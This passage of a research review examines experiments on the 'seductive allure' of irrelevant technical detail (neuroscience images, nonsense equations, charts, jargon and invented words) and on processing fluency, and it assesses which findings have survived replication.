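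Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect of brain images in four experiments, some of which directly replicated the 2008 work, but found one in a fifth. According to Tania Lombrozo in *‘Brain Porn’ Not So Seductive After All?*, participants in the fifth experiment read two invented research summaries, both with flawed reasoning, and judged the second more favourably if it was the only one with a three-dimensional brain image. Bennett and McLaughlin put the effect at d = 0.5 when the image followed a version without one, and at −0.02 when it came first.

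Readers seem to take little notice of a brain scan when they read only the article that contains it. But if they have just rated a similar article without a scan, they may treat the scan as a reason to give a higher rating, especially if both articles are weak and little else distinguishes them.

This could also account for McCabe and Castel's first two results, since their students rated articles with and without brain images. It can't account for the third, where each student saw only one version, but Michael's team failed to reproduce that result.

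Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017), in *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias*, described a first wave of studies that found evidence of the bias, a second that repeatedly failed to find it, and a third in which it reappeared under certain circumstances. Van Bavel and Packer, in *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion*, had already argued for looking at circumstances. They held that the effect of an image probably depends on whether it is central to the message and whether readers are willing and able to think the message through. That view is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that made brain images famous, that a scan makes research more credible in general.

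### A meaningless equation

Moving in mid-career from pure mathematics to social science led Eriksson to suspect that researchers there sometimes included mathematics to make a paper look impressive, and that colleagues with little mathematical training let them get away with it. Eriksson tested this suspicion in *The nonsense math effect* (2012).

The participants were 200 American adults from an online labour market. All reported having a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%, a doctorate for the rest) and some experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food-sharing among the Meriam, a foraging people of the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

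For each participant, Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. It mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave its equation, which begins TPP = T₀ − fT₀. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could reasonably stand for.

Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. For each person, Eriksson subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from the rating of the one with the equation. Half the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half in the other, so any difference in quality between the two papers roughly cancels out. The equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations of the per-person differences.

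The gain varied with the field of the participant's degree. The intervals in this table follow from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
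| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The medical group had only 16 people, so its true gain could be zero or larger than the humanities group's. The group from other fields gained 13.9 points, but its 31 people are also too few to show that it differed from the humanities and social science group. There is better evidence for a difference between the mathematics, science and technology group and the humanities and social science group, which Eriksson had predicted.

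The reason for the contrast is less clear because, as Eriksson acknowledged, people with science degrees may have differed from the others in many ways besides mathematical training. Experience with research did not seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

The experiment has some of the same weaknesses as the early work on neuroscience text. Eriksson did not test an abstract with an irrelevant sentence in plain English, so the added length may explain part of the gain. Each person also rated one abstract with the equation and one without, and this kind of comparison increased the effect of brain images in Schweitzer's fifth experiment. Readers who saw only one abstract might have given the equation less credit.

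The participants' higher ratings may have been partly reasonable. An abstract summarises a longer paper, so a reader who can't follow an equation in it could fairly assume that the paper explains the equation and that the researchers did more work than the rest of the abstract mentions. Eriksson, however, argued that unintelligible material should lower a rating, and suggested that people may tend to be impressed by what they do not understand. The participants rated only the quality of the research, not how satisfying they found an explanation or how firmly they believed the findings.

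### Charts and chemical formulas

Tal and Wansink (2014) reported in *Blinded with science* that adding a redundant chart made a claim more convincing. Incomprehension can't be the reason for such an effect, because a bar chart is much easier to follow than Eriksson's equation. Tal described the experiments in more detail in *Looks Like Science, Must Be True!* (2015), an article for the magazine The Jury Expert.

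In the first experiment, 61 online workers read about a new drug that had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47% in a company's trials. Half also saw a bar chart of these two percentages. Those who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a nine-point scale, against 6.12 for those who had only the text. With the chart, 97% said that the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% without it. These percentages correspond to 28 of 29 people and 21 of 31, so the comparison depends on a few people's answers.

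A second experiment with 56 Cornell students gave averages of 5.75 with a chart and 4.66 without. Some charts had a vertical axis starting at 50%, which makes the drop look bigger, but this made no difference. Students remembered the size of the reduction about equally well with and without a chart, so Tal and Wansink doubted that the charts had worked by making the text clearer. They argued that people believe a claim more when it comes with a graph because they associate graphs with science. The chart did have a larger effect on students who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science".

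The third experiment used a chemical formula with 57 visitors to a shopping mall. Those who saw the formula of an anti-inflammatory drug expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, while those who saw only a description expected 3.8 hours, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014). The p-value was .05, right at the usual threshold for significance. Tal reported another successful chart study from the same laboratory, with 111 participants.

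Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, thought that the chart might have helped people see how effective the drug was. Believing more in the drug would then be a reasonable response to clearer information. They ran four online replications with 623 people in total, and asked a comprehension question as well as one about the drug's effectiveness.

The chart did not make the claim more convincing in any of the four experiments. In the first three, there was no clear difference between text with a chart and text alone, and in the fourth the text alone was more convincing (p = .00013). The chart did seem to help people understand the information, though the gain was probably very small. With 56 students, Tal and Wansink could easily have missed a gain of that size.

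Small samples are unlikely to explain these failed replications. Tal and Wansink first found an effect of roughly half a standard deviation, and each replication had 60 to 90 people per group, which gave it a better than 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. In *A Multiverse Reanalysis of Likert-Type Responses*, Kay and Dragicevic analysed the same ratings in nine ways and reached the same conclusion each time. This makes a statistical artefact improbable, although the check is not independent because Dragicevic worked on both papers.

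Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the chemical formula. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science group, lists only one replication of Tal and Wansink's paper, a study by Dragicevic and Jansen that was about charts.

Wansink's record is another reason for caution. In September 2018, Cornell announced that an investigation had found academic misconduct by Wansink, including misreported data, "problematic statistical techniques" and a failure to preserve research results, the Associated Press reported. Medical journals had retracted six of his papers the day before, bringing the total to 13, according to KBZK's *Celebrated food researcher to step down after research is questioned* (2018). In a statement that Retraction Watch published in *Wansink admits mistakes* (2018), he admitted errors, such as giving the wrong ages for the children in two papers, but denied fraud.

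The chart paper had not been retracted when Discover looked into it in *Three Years Later, Coauthor of “Blinded with Science” Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (March 2018). Tal told the magazine that Wansink was only the second author, and that Tal had personally designed, run and analysed the study to test a specific hypothesis. Tal said that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and found the same results. A reanalysis can confirm that the published figures follow from the data, but testing whether the effect is real requires new participants. The four failed replications are therefore a better reason to doubt the chart effect than Wansink's conduct in other projects.

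### How well the cues have held up

The evidence for an effect is weakest for charts. The replications had about ten times as many participants as Tal and Wansink's first experiment, and the only clear difference they found was in the opposite direction. The evidence for brain images is slightly better. Bennett and McLaughlin converted the pooled result from Michael's team to 0.13 standard deviations, about a third of the original effect, and Schweitzer's fifth experiment suggests that the effect may be larger when readers can compare.

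The evidence is too limited to say whether the effects of equations and chemical formulas are real, but it is stronger for equations. Eriksson's experiment had more than three times as many participants as the formula experiment and a p-value of .004, and Eriksson correctly predicted which readers would resist the effect. A repeat with separate groups of readers and an irrelevant sentence in plain English would settle most of the remaining doubts.

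None of these cues has as much support as neuroscience text. For charts and brain images, this may be because they added no new information. Tal and Wansink's chart only repeated numbers from the text, and McCabe and Castel described the data in their brain images as redundant. The frontal lobe sentence and Eriksson's equation both add something new, which readers could mistake for another finding. A chemical formula is also new to the reader, so if this explanation is right, the formula effect should replicate better than the chart effect did.

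## Why irrelevant technical detail satisfies readers

In 2018, Weisberg and colleagues listed several proposed reasons for the seductive allure effect that apply only to neuroscience. Many people think of the mind as separate from the brain, so learning that a brain process lies behind a thought may surprise and interest them. Neuroscientists' expensive machines and attractive pictures may also impress readers. People who doubt that psychology is a science may welcome anything else a writer adds to a psychological explanation.

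These reasons can't be the whole explanation, because Eriksson's equation and the charged leptons that Cruz and Lombrozo used raised ratings without any mention of the brain. Hook and Farah also found that people who separate mind from brain reacted to brain scans much like everyone else. The better-supported accounts apply to explanations in general. Readers may value detail from a more basic science, trust writers who sound like experts, or assume that an unfamiliar term supplies a step missing from the explanation.

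### Detail from a more basic science

A reductive explanation accounts for something in terms of its smaller parts or more fundamental processes, as when a chemist explains a molecule's behaviour in terms of its atoms. This is often the right way to explain things. In Penn Almanac's *People Prefer Reductive Explanations*, Weisberg said that anyone explaining how a car works has to stop talking about the whole car at some point. Readers who have learned that good explanations often refer to a lower level might favour any explanation that does so, even if the lower level adds nothing.

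Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this idea in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* in 2016. They ordered six sciences from social science at the top, through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry, to physics at the bottom, and wrote explanations of four phenomena from each. In one phenomenon, male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females but bob faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation is that the males are defending territory and bob as a threat. The bad explanation is that they are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season.

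In both explanations, the reductive version ends with a statement that aggressive behaviour is associated with raised testosterone. The non-reductive version ends instead with a remark that head-bobbing is typical of the species. The four versions differed in length by at most four words, so length can't explain a difference in ratings. Experts in each field confirmed that the reductive material added no explanation.

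The participants, 147 online workers and 112 undergraduates, each rated 12 explanations from −3 to +3, either all with reductive detail or all without it. The average rating was 1.26 with the detail and 1.04 without, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is close to the effect of neuroscience in the 2015 experiment that controlled for length. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a much larger difference.

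Among the individual sciences, the effect was statistically clear only for psychology with added neuroscience. In physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, it was in the same direction but missed the usual threshold for significance. In social science, adding psychology lowered ratings from 1.13 to 0.90, the opposite of what a general preference for reduction predicts. Hopkins and colleagues suggested that people dislike explanations about individual persons, which fits the low public opinion of psychology. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

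A critic could also object that the testosterone sentence does tell readers that hormones are involved. Weisberg and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by leaving out the explanations. They gave 82 people descriptions of phenomena and asked which methods would help scientists explain them, with options ranging from analysing atomic structure to analysing statistics about whole societies. People mostly chose methods from the phenomenon's own science or the science one level below it. Hopkins and colleagues reported early results in which these made up 46% and 37% of selections, respectively.

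People have a fairly sensible idea of which sciences bear on which questions, and don't think physics is the best way to study everything. That idea would help them decide where to look for an answer, but it misleads them when a writer mentions the right kind of science without using it to explain anything.

If the preference is a rule of thumb like this, readers should rely on it less when they know the subject. The same team recruited 580 people with graduate training in one of the six sciences or in philosophy for *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019). The prediction would fit Bennett and McLaughlin's view that specific knowledge protects people. A chemist can tell which chemical facts matter to a reaction, but has little more to go on than anyone else when reading about lizards.

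### Two kinds of failed replication

Attempts to repeat the 2016 result have mostly failed, though some failures are more informative than others. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) covers 176 replications from a graduate methods course at Stanford. Each student had ten weeks and a share of the class budget to repeat a published experiment. One student repeated the journal version of the reductive study. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, reports that neither reductive detail (p = .376) nor the quality of the explanation (p = .062) had a significant effect on ratings.

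The second of these null results makes the first weak evidence against a reductive preference. In 2016, good explanations scored 1.23 points higher than bad ones, a difference more than five times as large as the effect of reductive detail. Lay readers in many other experiments have also preferred good explanations. If the student's experiment could not clearly detect that preference, it had little chance of detecting a much smaller one. It may have had too few participants, or they may not have read carefully.

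The course's record gives some reason to suspect low statistical power. The median replication had 59 participants. Replications averaged a success score of 36% when the experiment compared separate groups, as the reductive study did, and 65% when it compared each person's own responses. Boyce and others later reported second attempts at 17 failed class replications. Five of these attempts mostly or fully reproduced the original results. They suspected that larger samples or changes such as attention checks had made the difference.

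The three preregistered experiments in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* are harder to dismiss, because they reused some of the original materials and procedures. The researchers thought the effect might be weaker than people had believed, or might be changing over time. In a 2023 conference presentation of this work, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility Ratings*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues also reported no differences between politicised and other topics, or between conservative and liberal participants. An effect in one political group is therefore unlikely to have cancelled out an opposite effect in another.

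A general preference for reductive detail, if there is one, is probably small. There is much better evidence that people prefer explanations of psychology that include neuroscience, so a complete account needs something besides reduction.

### Trust in people who sound like experts

Readers may take technical language as a sign that the writer knows the subject, which is often reasonable outside the laboratory. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* notes that people usually have limited information for checking an explanation, so they must also judge how much to trust its source.

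The social scientist Dan Sperber described an extreme case, which he called the guru effect, in which readers judge a passage to be profound because they have failed to understand it. A reader who already trusts a writer assumes that an obscure sentence is worth some effort. If the effort fails, the reader blames their own limitations and takes the difficulty as a sign of depth. Other admirers do the same, and each can take the others' admiration as a further reason for trust. The writer's reputation can then rise well above what any one reader could justify.

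Eriksson's suggestion that people are impressed by mathematics they don't understand is similar to Sperber's account. But Sperber describes readers who already trust the author, whereas most of these experiments use explanations with no named author. Any authority these explanations have must come from the text itself, from the experimenters' assurance that the findings are solid, or from the standing of the science it mentions.

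The standing of a science does not predict well how people rate explanations that draw on it. Hopkins and colleagues asked participants to rate each discipline for its rigour, its prestige and how much more its experts know than ordinary people. Sciences lower on the ladder received higher combined ratings, except that neuroscience scored higher than physics, chemistry and biology.

That exception helps separate the effect of prestige from that of reduction. Adding biology to a neuroscience explanation brings in a more basic but less admired science, and ratings rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. Ratings fell when psychology was added to social science explanations, even though psychology is the more admired discipline. Prestige had also predicted ratings poorly in Fernandez-Duque's experiments.

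Readers could still be responding to the writer's apparent expertise rather than the field's prestige. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this as an alternative to their own account.

### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo proposed that readers notice that a circular explanation is missing a step, and then assume that the jargon is that step. They tested this idea in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants in total.

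One of their questions was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The plain circular answer was that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. This explains very little, because cancer already involves a change in how cells replicate. The jargon version added "specifically, changing base excision repair". Base excision repair is a process by which cells mend damaged DNA, but readers aren't told this, or how a candle could interfere with it. They can still suppose that base excision repair connects candles with cancer.

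If jargon works by seeming to fill gaps, it should help less when an explanation has fewer gaps. The researchers therefore wrote two fuller kinds of explanation. In the minimal one, burning candles sets off unspecified physical, chemical and biological changes, and cells end up replicating without control. In the complete one, the candles release dangerous chemicals, which attach to genetic material and damage it, so cells multiply out of control. A separate group of more than 730 people rated each kind on a scale from 1 to 7.

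| Kind of explanation | Satisfaction with plain version | Change when jargon was added | Change when jargon replaced plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

Adding jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying. Their ratings rose about 60% of the way to those of plain minimal explanations, although the jargon gave readers no information they could use. Replacing plain words with jargon made the fuller explanations less satisfying, presumably because readers had understood the words it replaced.

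In the next experiment, 1,014 people rated how many gaps an explanation had or how large the gaps were. A gap meant missing information that a reader would need for a complete explanation. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and made them seem to have fewer gaps. It did not raise satisfaction with complete explanations, and its effect on their perceived gaps was weaker.

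Cruz and Lombrozo then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of jargon's effect on satisfaction with circular explanations came through perceived gaps. They estimated that 0.48 points of the effect did and 0.37 points did not. This fits their account, but the same people gave both ratings within moments of each other. A reader who likes an explanation for some other reason may also report fewer gaps in it.

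Jargon made the writer seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying. This suggests that an impression of expertise is not enough to satisfy readers. However, perceived expertise rose somewhat more for circular explanations, which could account for part of the difference. Readers of circular explanations also had little to judge besides the writer's apparent competence, because they were given no mechanism.

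Jargon can fill a gap in an explanation only if readers have some trust in it. As Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge, their results probably require readers to assume that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. A reader who suspected a bluff would not treat "base excision repair" as the missing step. It is more plausible that trust lets jargon fill a gap than that trust and gap-filling satisfy readers separately.

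### Invented words

Real jargon may have taught readers a little, so the researchers scrambled the letters of the technical terms. An explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases mentioned "dryholysis and egenacidosis" instead of hydrolysis and acidogenesis. The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying with these words than without them. The gaps they perceived in the explanations accounted for this effect, with no clear effect left over.

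The gain was about 0.4 points, roughly half the gain from real jargon in the previous experiment. Some of the original effect may have come from words that readers partly recognised, such as the ordinary word "repair", though the two experiments had different participants. For the experiment with social media posts, the team removed such hints and replaced the phrase "base excision repair" with "bensatonicity". The gain was then about 0.3 points.

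The social media experiment compared separate groups of readers, but every participant first saw two other posts, one with jargon and one without. The researchers included these partly to make people more sensitive to jargon, so someone who came across a single post might react less.

Invented words are a problem for the reductive account, because "bensatonicity" belongs to no science. Readers may have taken it for a term from biology or chemistry, but then their own guess about the word satisfied them, rather than any reductive information in the text.

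### Do readers learn something useful?

Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, defend readers who like reductive circular explanations. One of their examples is the explanation that vocal cords change pitch by altering the frequency at which the air vibrates. This is circular because changing pitch is the same thing as changing that frequency. But it suggests that a good explanation would describe how vocal cords alter vibrations, which narrows the search for one.

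In one study, 260 people rated how much insight explanatory sentences gave, on a 100-point slider. Compared with circular sentences in everyday terms, reductive circular sentences scored about 12 points higher and sentences that named a real mechanism scored about 20 points higher. In a second study with 89 people, participants who found a reductive sentence more insightful also tended to say that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms (a correlation of 0.50) and would help them search for more information (0.42).

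These correlations could arise if people who liked a sentence rated it highly on everything. Meyer and Keil also found no sign that people who already knew a sentence's content thought it less insightful, which would be surprising if readers were just learning a new fact from it. But only 32 of the 178 ratings came from such people, and the statistical evidence hardly favoured either a difference or no difference.

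Real scientific terms may appeal to readers partly because they hint at where to look further. An invented word can't give a useful hint, although readers might think it does. Cruz and Lombrozo don't go as far as calling readers irrational. A term that a reader doesn't understand can indicate that someone else has the relevant knowledge. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true, so readers can be more satisfied with an explanation and still want someone to check it.

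Liquin and Lombrozo (2021), in *Motivated to learn*, compared what readers thought they had learned with what they could recall. They gave people good and bad explanations with and without irrelevant reductive details. The details made readers more satisfied and made them feel they had learned more that was relevant to the question. This feeling accounted for the whole effect on satisfaction, but a general sense of having learned something did not.

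The details did not improve recall. The data were about 28 times as probable if the details had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested. Recall is a limited measure of understanding, but people who had learned something relevant should have been able to report some of it.

In another experiment, Liquin and Lombrozo showed that the feeling of learning can cause satisfaction. Participants took a sham test of which explanations they would learn most from. The researchers then labelled explanations "high learning" or "low learning" at random. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction 0.24 points higher for explanations labelled "high learning" than for those labelled "low learning".

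### What gap-filling leaves unexplained

Adding jargon to minimal explanations did not make them more satisfying. It should have helped them too, because an explanation such as "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" leaves out nearly everything a reader might want to know. One possible reason is that readers rated the minimal explanations as considerably harder to understand with jargon, whereas jargon had little such effect on the circular ones. The loss of readability could have offset a gain from filling gaps, but nobody has tested this.

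The other difficulty for gap-filling is that good explanations often benefit from irrelevant detail too. They did in Fernandez-Duque's experiments, and Liquin and Lombrozo found no sign that reductive details helped bad explanations more than good ones. In the 2016 study of six sciences, the details raised online workers' ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and barely changed their ratings of good ones, but undergraduates did not show this difference clearly. A defender of gap-filling can reply that a good explanation may still have gaps. For example, people overestimate what others know because they have trouble taking another point of view. This explanation leaves open why they have that trouble, and a sentence about the frontal lobes could seem to fill the gap.

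This reply is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any result unless they measure the gaps in each explanation beforehand. For now, gap-filling is the best account of why jargon makes short circular explanations more satisfying, but it is a less certain account of the effect of neuroscience in general.

### Asking readers to explain

If readers are satisfied because they think a gap has been filled, making them look for what filled it should reduce their satisfaction. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used a similar method in 2002 to demonstrate the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because writing an explanation had exposed missing steps that people hadn't noticed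 when the device merely felt familiar.

Cruz and Lombrozo adapted this in two experiments. In one, 1,026 people rated explanations and then answered a question about each, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The complete explanations contained the answers, but the circular ones did not. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each question before rating the explanation again. Jargon raised ratings of circular explanations by about 0.95 points before the question and 0.55 afterwards.

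In the other experiment, 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own. This reduced the advantage from about 1.1 points to 0.5. In both experiments, the gaps in explanations with jargon became more apparent, and this accounted for much or all of the fall in satisfaction.

Both exercises left about half the effect in place. The advantage shrank partly because ratings of the plain explanations rose, which disillusionment alone doesn't explain. Neither experiment included a group that rated the circular explanations twice without doing the exercise, so some of the change may come from rating the same text again after a delay. Still, the exercises are easy to use. A reader can ask what the technical term does in any explanation and try to say the same thing without the term.

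Before writing, participants also predicted how good another person would think their explanation was. Their predictions were about 0.8 points higher when the explanation they had read contained jargon. After writing, the difference fell to about 0.2 points. Confidence dropped for the topics with jargon, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but rose slightly for the topics without it, perhaps because participants found that they could do better than the poor explanation they had read.

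Only 22% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. (The researchers left out participants who had copied from the internet, used a chatbot or declined to answer.) In the final study, 421 other people rated the explanations that included the jargon 0.92 points higher than explanations based on plain texts. Explanations without the jargon, written by people who had read it, scored only 0.14 points higher than those based on plain texts, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who reproduced the jargon may have been better at explaining, so the jargon may not account for the whole 0.92-point difference.

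People underestimated how well others would rate their explanations, whether or not they had read jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that reading jargon would make people overestimate how good their explanations were. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also tested whether people who expected higher ratings received them. Before writing, the correlation between expected and actual ratings was 0.15 for people who had read plain texts and 0.16 for those who read jargon and went on to reproduce it. For those who read jargon but did not reproduce it, the correlation was 0.06, too low to distinguish from zero, and it rose to 0.16 after they had written their explanations.

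The researchers described the people who lost the jargon as uniquely poor at predicting their ratings. That claim is too strong, because correlations of 0.06 and 0.15 could easily differ by chance in samples of this size. All the correlations were low, and the ratings were themselves the opinions of lay readers. Someone who predicted them perfectly would know what other people like in an explanation, but might not know why candy flashes when it breaks.

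## Processing fluency and explanations that are easy to take in

Jargon can make a circular explanation more satisfying even when readers find it harder to follow. This seems to conflict with other research, in which people judge things more favourably when they are easy to take in. They are more inclined to believe a statement that is easy to process, and they expect to remember more from a smoothly delivered lecture. Some of these findings have held up much better than others, and only a few concern explanations.

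### From ease to judgement

The usual account of processing fluency has three steps. Some feature of a text, such as its wording or print, makes it quick to process. The reader notices the ease, usually as a vague feeling with no obvious cause. The reader then treats that feeling as information about whatever they are judging, so ease can seem like a sign that a statement is true or that they have learned a lot.

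Readers have some reason to trust explanations that are easy to take in. A reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) of a meta-analysis on repetition noted that ease tends to accompany coherence, fit with what a person already knows and agreement among other people. These are all good reasons to believe something. People make mistakes because they are poor at telling where the ease came from, so they may attribute it to the argument when it came from the font.

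Perceptual ease is how easily a person can see or hear the words. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, trace it to factors such as colour contrast, fonts, handwriting, recording clarity and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Linguistic ease depends on the wording, and common words and simple sentences increase it. Repetition also helps, because the second time the reader recognises the look of the words and grasps their meaning faster.

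Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed work on different ways of producing fluency in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009). They concluded that "fluency exerts the same influence on judgments independently of how it is generated". If they are right, researchers could use an experiment with coloured text to predict how readers will react to plain prose.

The third step of the account predicts that people should stop relying on ease once they can see an irrelevant cause for it. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested this by waiting until a departmental printer ran low on toner and then printing an application essay on it. Some of the 27 Stanford students in the study read the faint, streaky copy, and the others read a normal one. Those with the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent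 (5.0 out of 7, against 4.0). Oppenheimer's explanation is that they blamed the printer for the difficulty and then overcorrected.

Oppenheimer had predicted this result, but with 27 people the true difference could be anything from about a quarter of a point to nearly two points. His explanation is also flexible, because a hard-to-read page can lower or raise ratings depending on whether readers find the cause obvious, and he acknowledged that what counts as obvious varies with the situation. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) likewise argue that the effect of processing ease depends on how people interpret it and on whether they want certainty. Because the theory can fit such different results, researchers need to make their predictions in advance to test it.

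### Repetition and colour contrast

In the best-known test of perceptual ease, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white screen in colours that were easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance.

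Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, report that colour contrast had an effect of only 0.13 standard deviations. They cite other experiments on contrast that found effects of 0.51 and 1.65.

More recent evidence suggests that the small figure is nearer the truth, or even too high. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies based on the experiment that had found 0.51. That experiment had suggested that contrast matters most when it changes unexpectedly, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. In the new studies, people read high-contrast statements faster, as the fluency account predicts, but neither contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected judgements of truth. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and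 Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

Repetition has much stronger support. In a typical experiment, people read trivia statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they judge those statements mixed with new ones, and rate the repeated ones as truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found an average effect of g = 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

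The correction was needed because small studies with null or negative results were scarce. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate missing statistics for most of the 366 effects, but the average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 whichever plausible values they used. Individual results vary widely. If true effects follow a bell curve, the variances in the meta-analysis imply that about one in five would be below zero. Differences in method explain some of this variation. Asking people to judge the truth of statements when they first see them, or labelling the statements as true or false at that point, seems to weaken the effect.

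The reviewer of the meta-analysis objected that the results don't show that how easy something is to understand matters more than how easy it is to see, because nobody had adjusted the colour contrasts and the repetitions to feel equally easy. Contrast might just produce the same feeling more weakly.

In the first experiment of *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020), 264 online workers saw statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. The repetitions were paraphrases, so only the meaning was familiar. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" was repeated in quite different words. Some participants judged whether the statements were true, and others judged how attractive they looked. Across two experiments, repetition had the larger effect on truth and contrast had the larger effect on attractiveness. If contrast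 were simply the weaker manipulation, it should have had the smaller effect on both judgements.

People can also learn to treat ease from high contrast differently from ease from repetition. Silva and colleagues had people practise on a set of statements in which all the high-contrast ones were false. Afterwards people took high contrast as a sign of falsehood but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. Alter and Oppenheimer's claim that the source of ease makes no difference is therefore probably wrong, at least when readers meet several sources at once.

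It isn't certain that repetition affects judgements by making statements easier to process. Ye and colleagues describe an alternative account in which repeating a statement strengthens the links between its concepts in memory, and people judge the statement by how coherent those links are. The two accounts are compatible, and the size of the repetition effect doesn't favour either.

All of these experiments measured belief in single statements, mostly trivia, headlines or marketing claims. Participants did not judge explanations. A circular explanation repeats its finding in other words, which might make the finding seem a little truer. In most seductive allure experiments, though, participants already know that the finding is established.

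### Needlessly long words

Oppenheimer's other experiments are closer to ordinary reading. In a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced every third word. Each of 71 students read one excerpt and decided whether to admit the applicant.

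Swapping in longer words from a thesaurus could have made the prose clumsy as well as complex, so Oppenheimer compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one plainer than the other. But the plainer one might have been the work of a more skilful translator, so in a third experiment he used the thesaurus to replace words of nine or more letters in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. If mechanical swaps spoil prose, this should have lowered ratings, but it raised them. A fourth experiment kept the wording the same and used an italic font that was hard to read.

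The p-values in this table are two-sided and are calculated from the test statistics in the paper. The first row uses a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to +7 (confident acceptance), and the other rows are ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

| Text | Students | Easier version | Harder version | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application essays, longest synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 | .09 |
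| Descartes, when readers knew the author | 39 in both Descartes groups | 6.5 | 5.6 | .06 for both groups together |
| Descartes, when they did not | | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| Dissertation abstract, shorter synonyms | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | .05 |
| Application essay, font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | .10 |

Oppenheimer reports all four experiments as significant at the 5% level, but none of these comparisons clearly passes the usual two-sided test. In the first experiment, a test for a steady decline from the plain essays to the most complex ones does pass. Four results in the predicted direction are more convincing together than any one alone. However, selective reporting would also produce a run of results this close to the threshold, so the effect should be tested in larger samples.

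The evidence that difficulty caused the lower ratings is weaker still. Oppenheimer asked readers how hard each passage was, and their answers reliably accounted for the lower ratings in the first experiment but not in the second or third.

The students were also rating the author or deciding on an application, not judging an explanation. Oppenheimer noted that Stanford students could understand the long words and were motivated to try. Specialists might find their own field's jargon easy, and might think less of a writer who avoided it. Oppenheimer chose the dissertation abstract because it had the highest proportion of long words of 25 abstracts, so simplifying an ordinary text may have a smaller benefit.

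### Fluent lecturers

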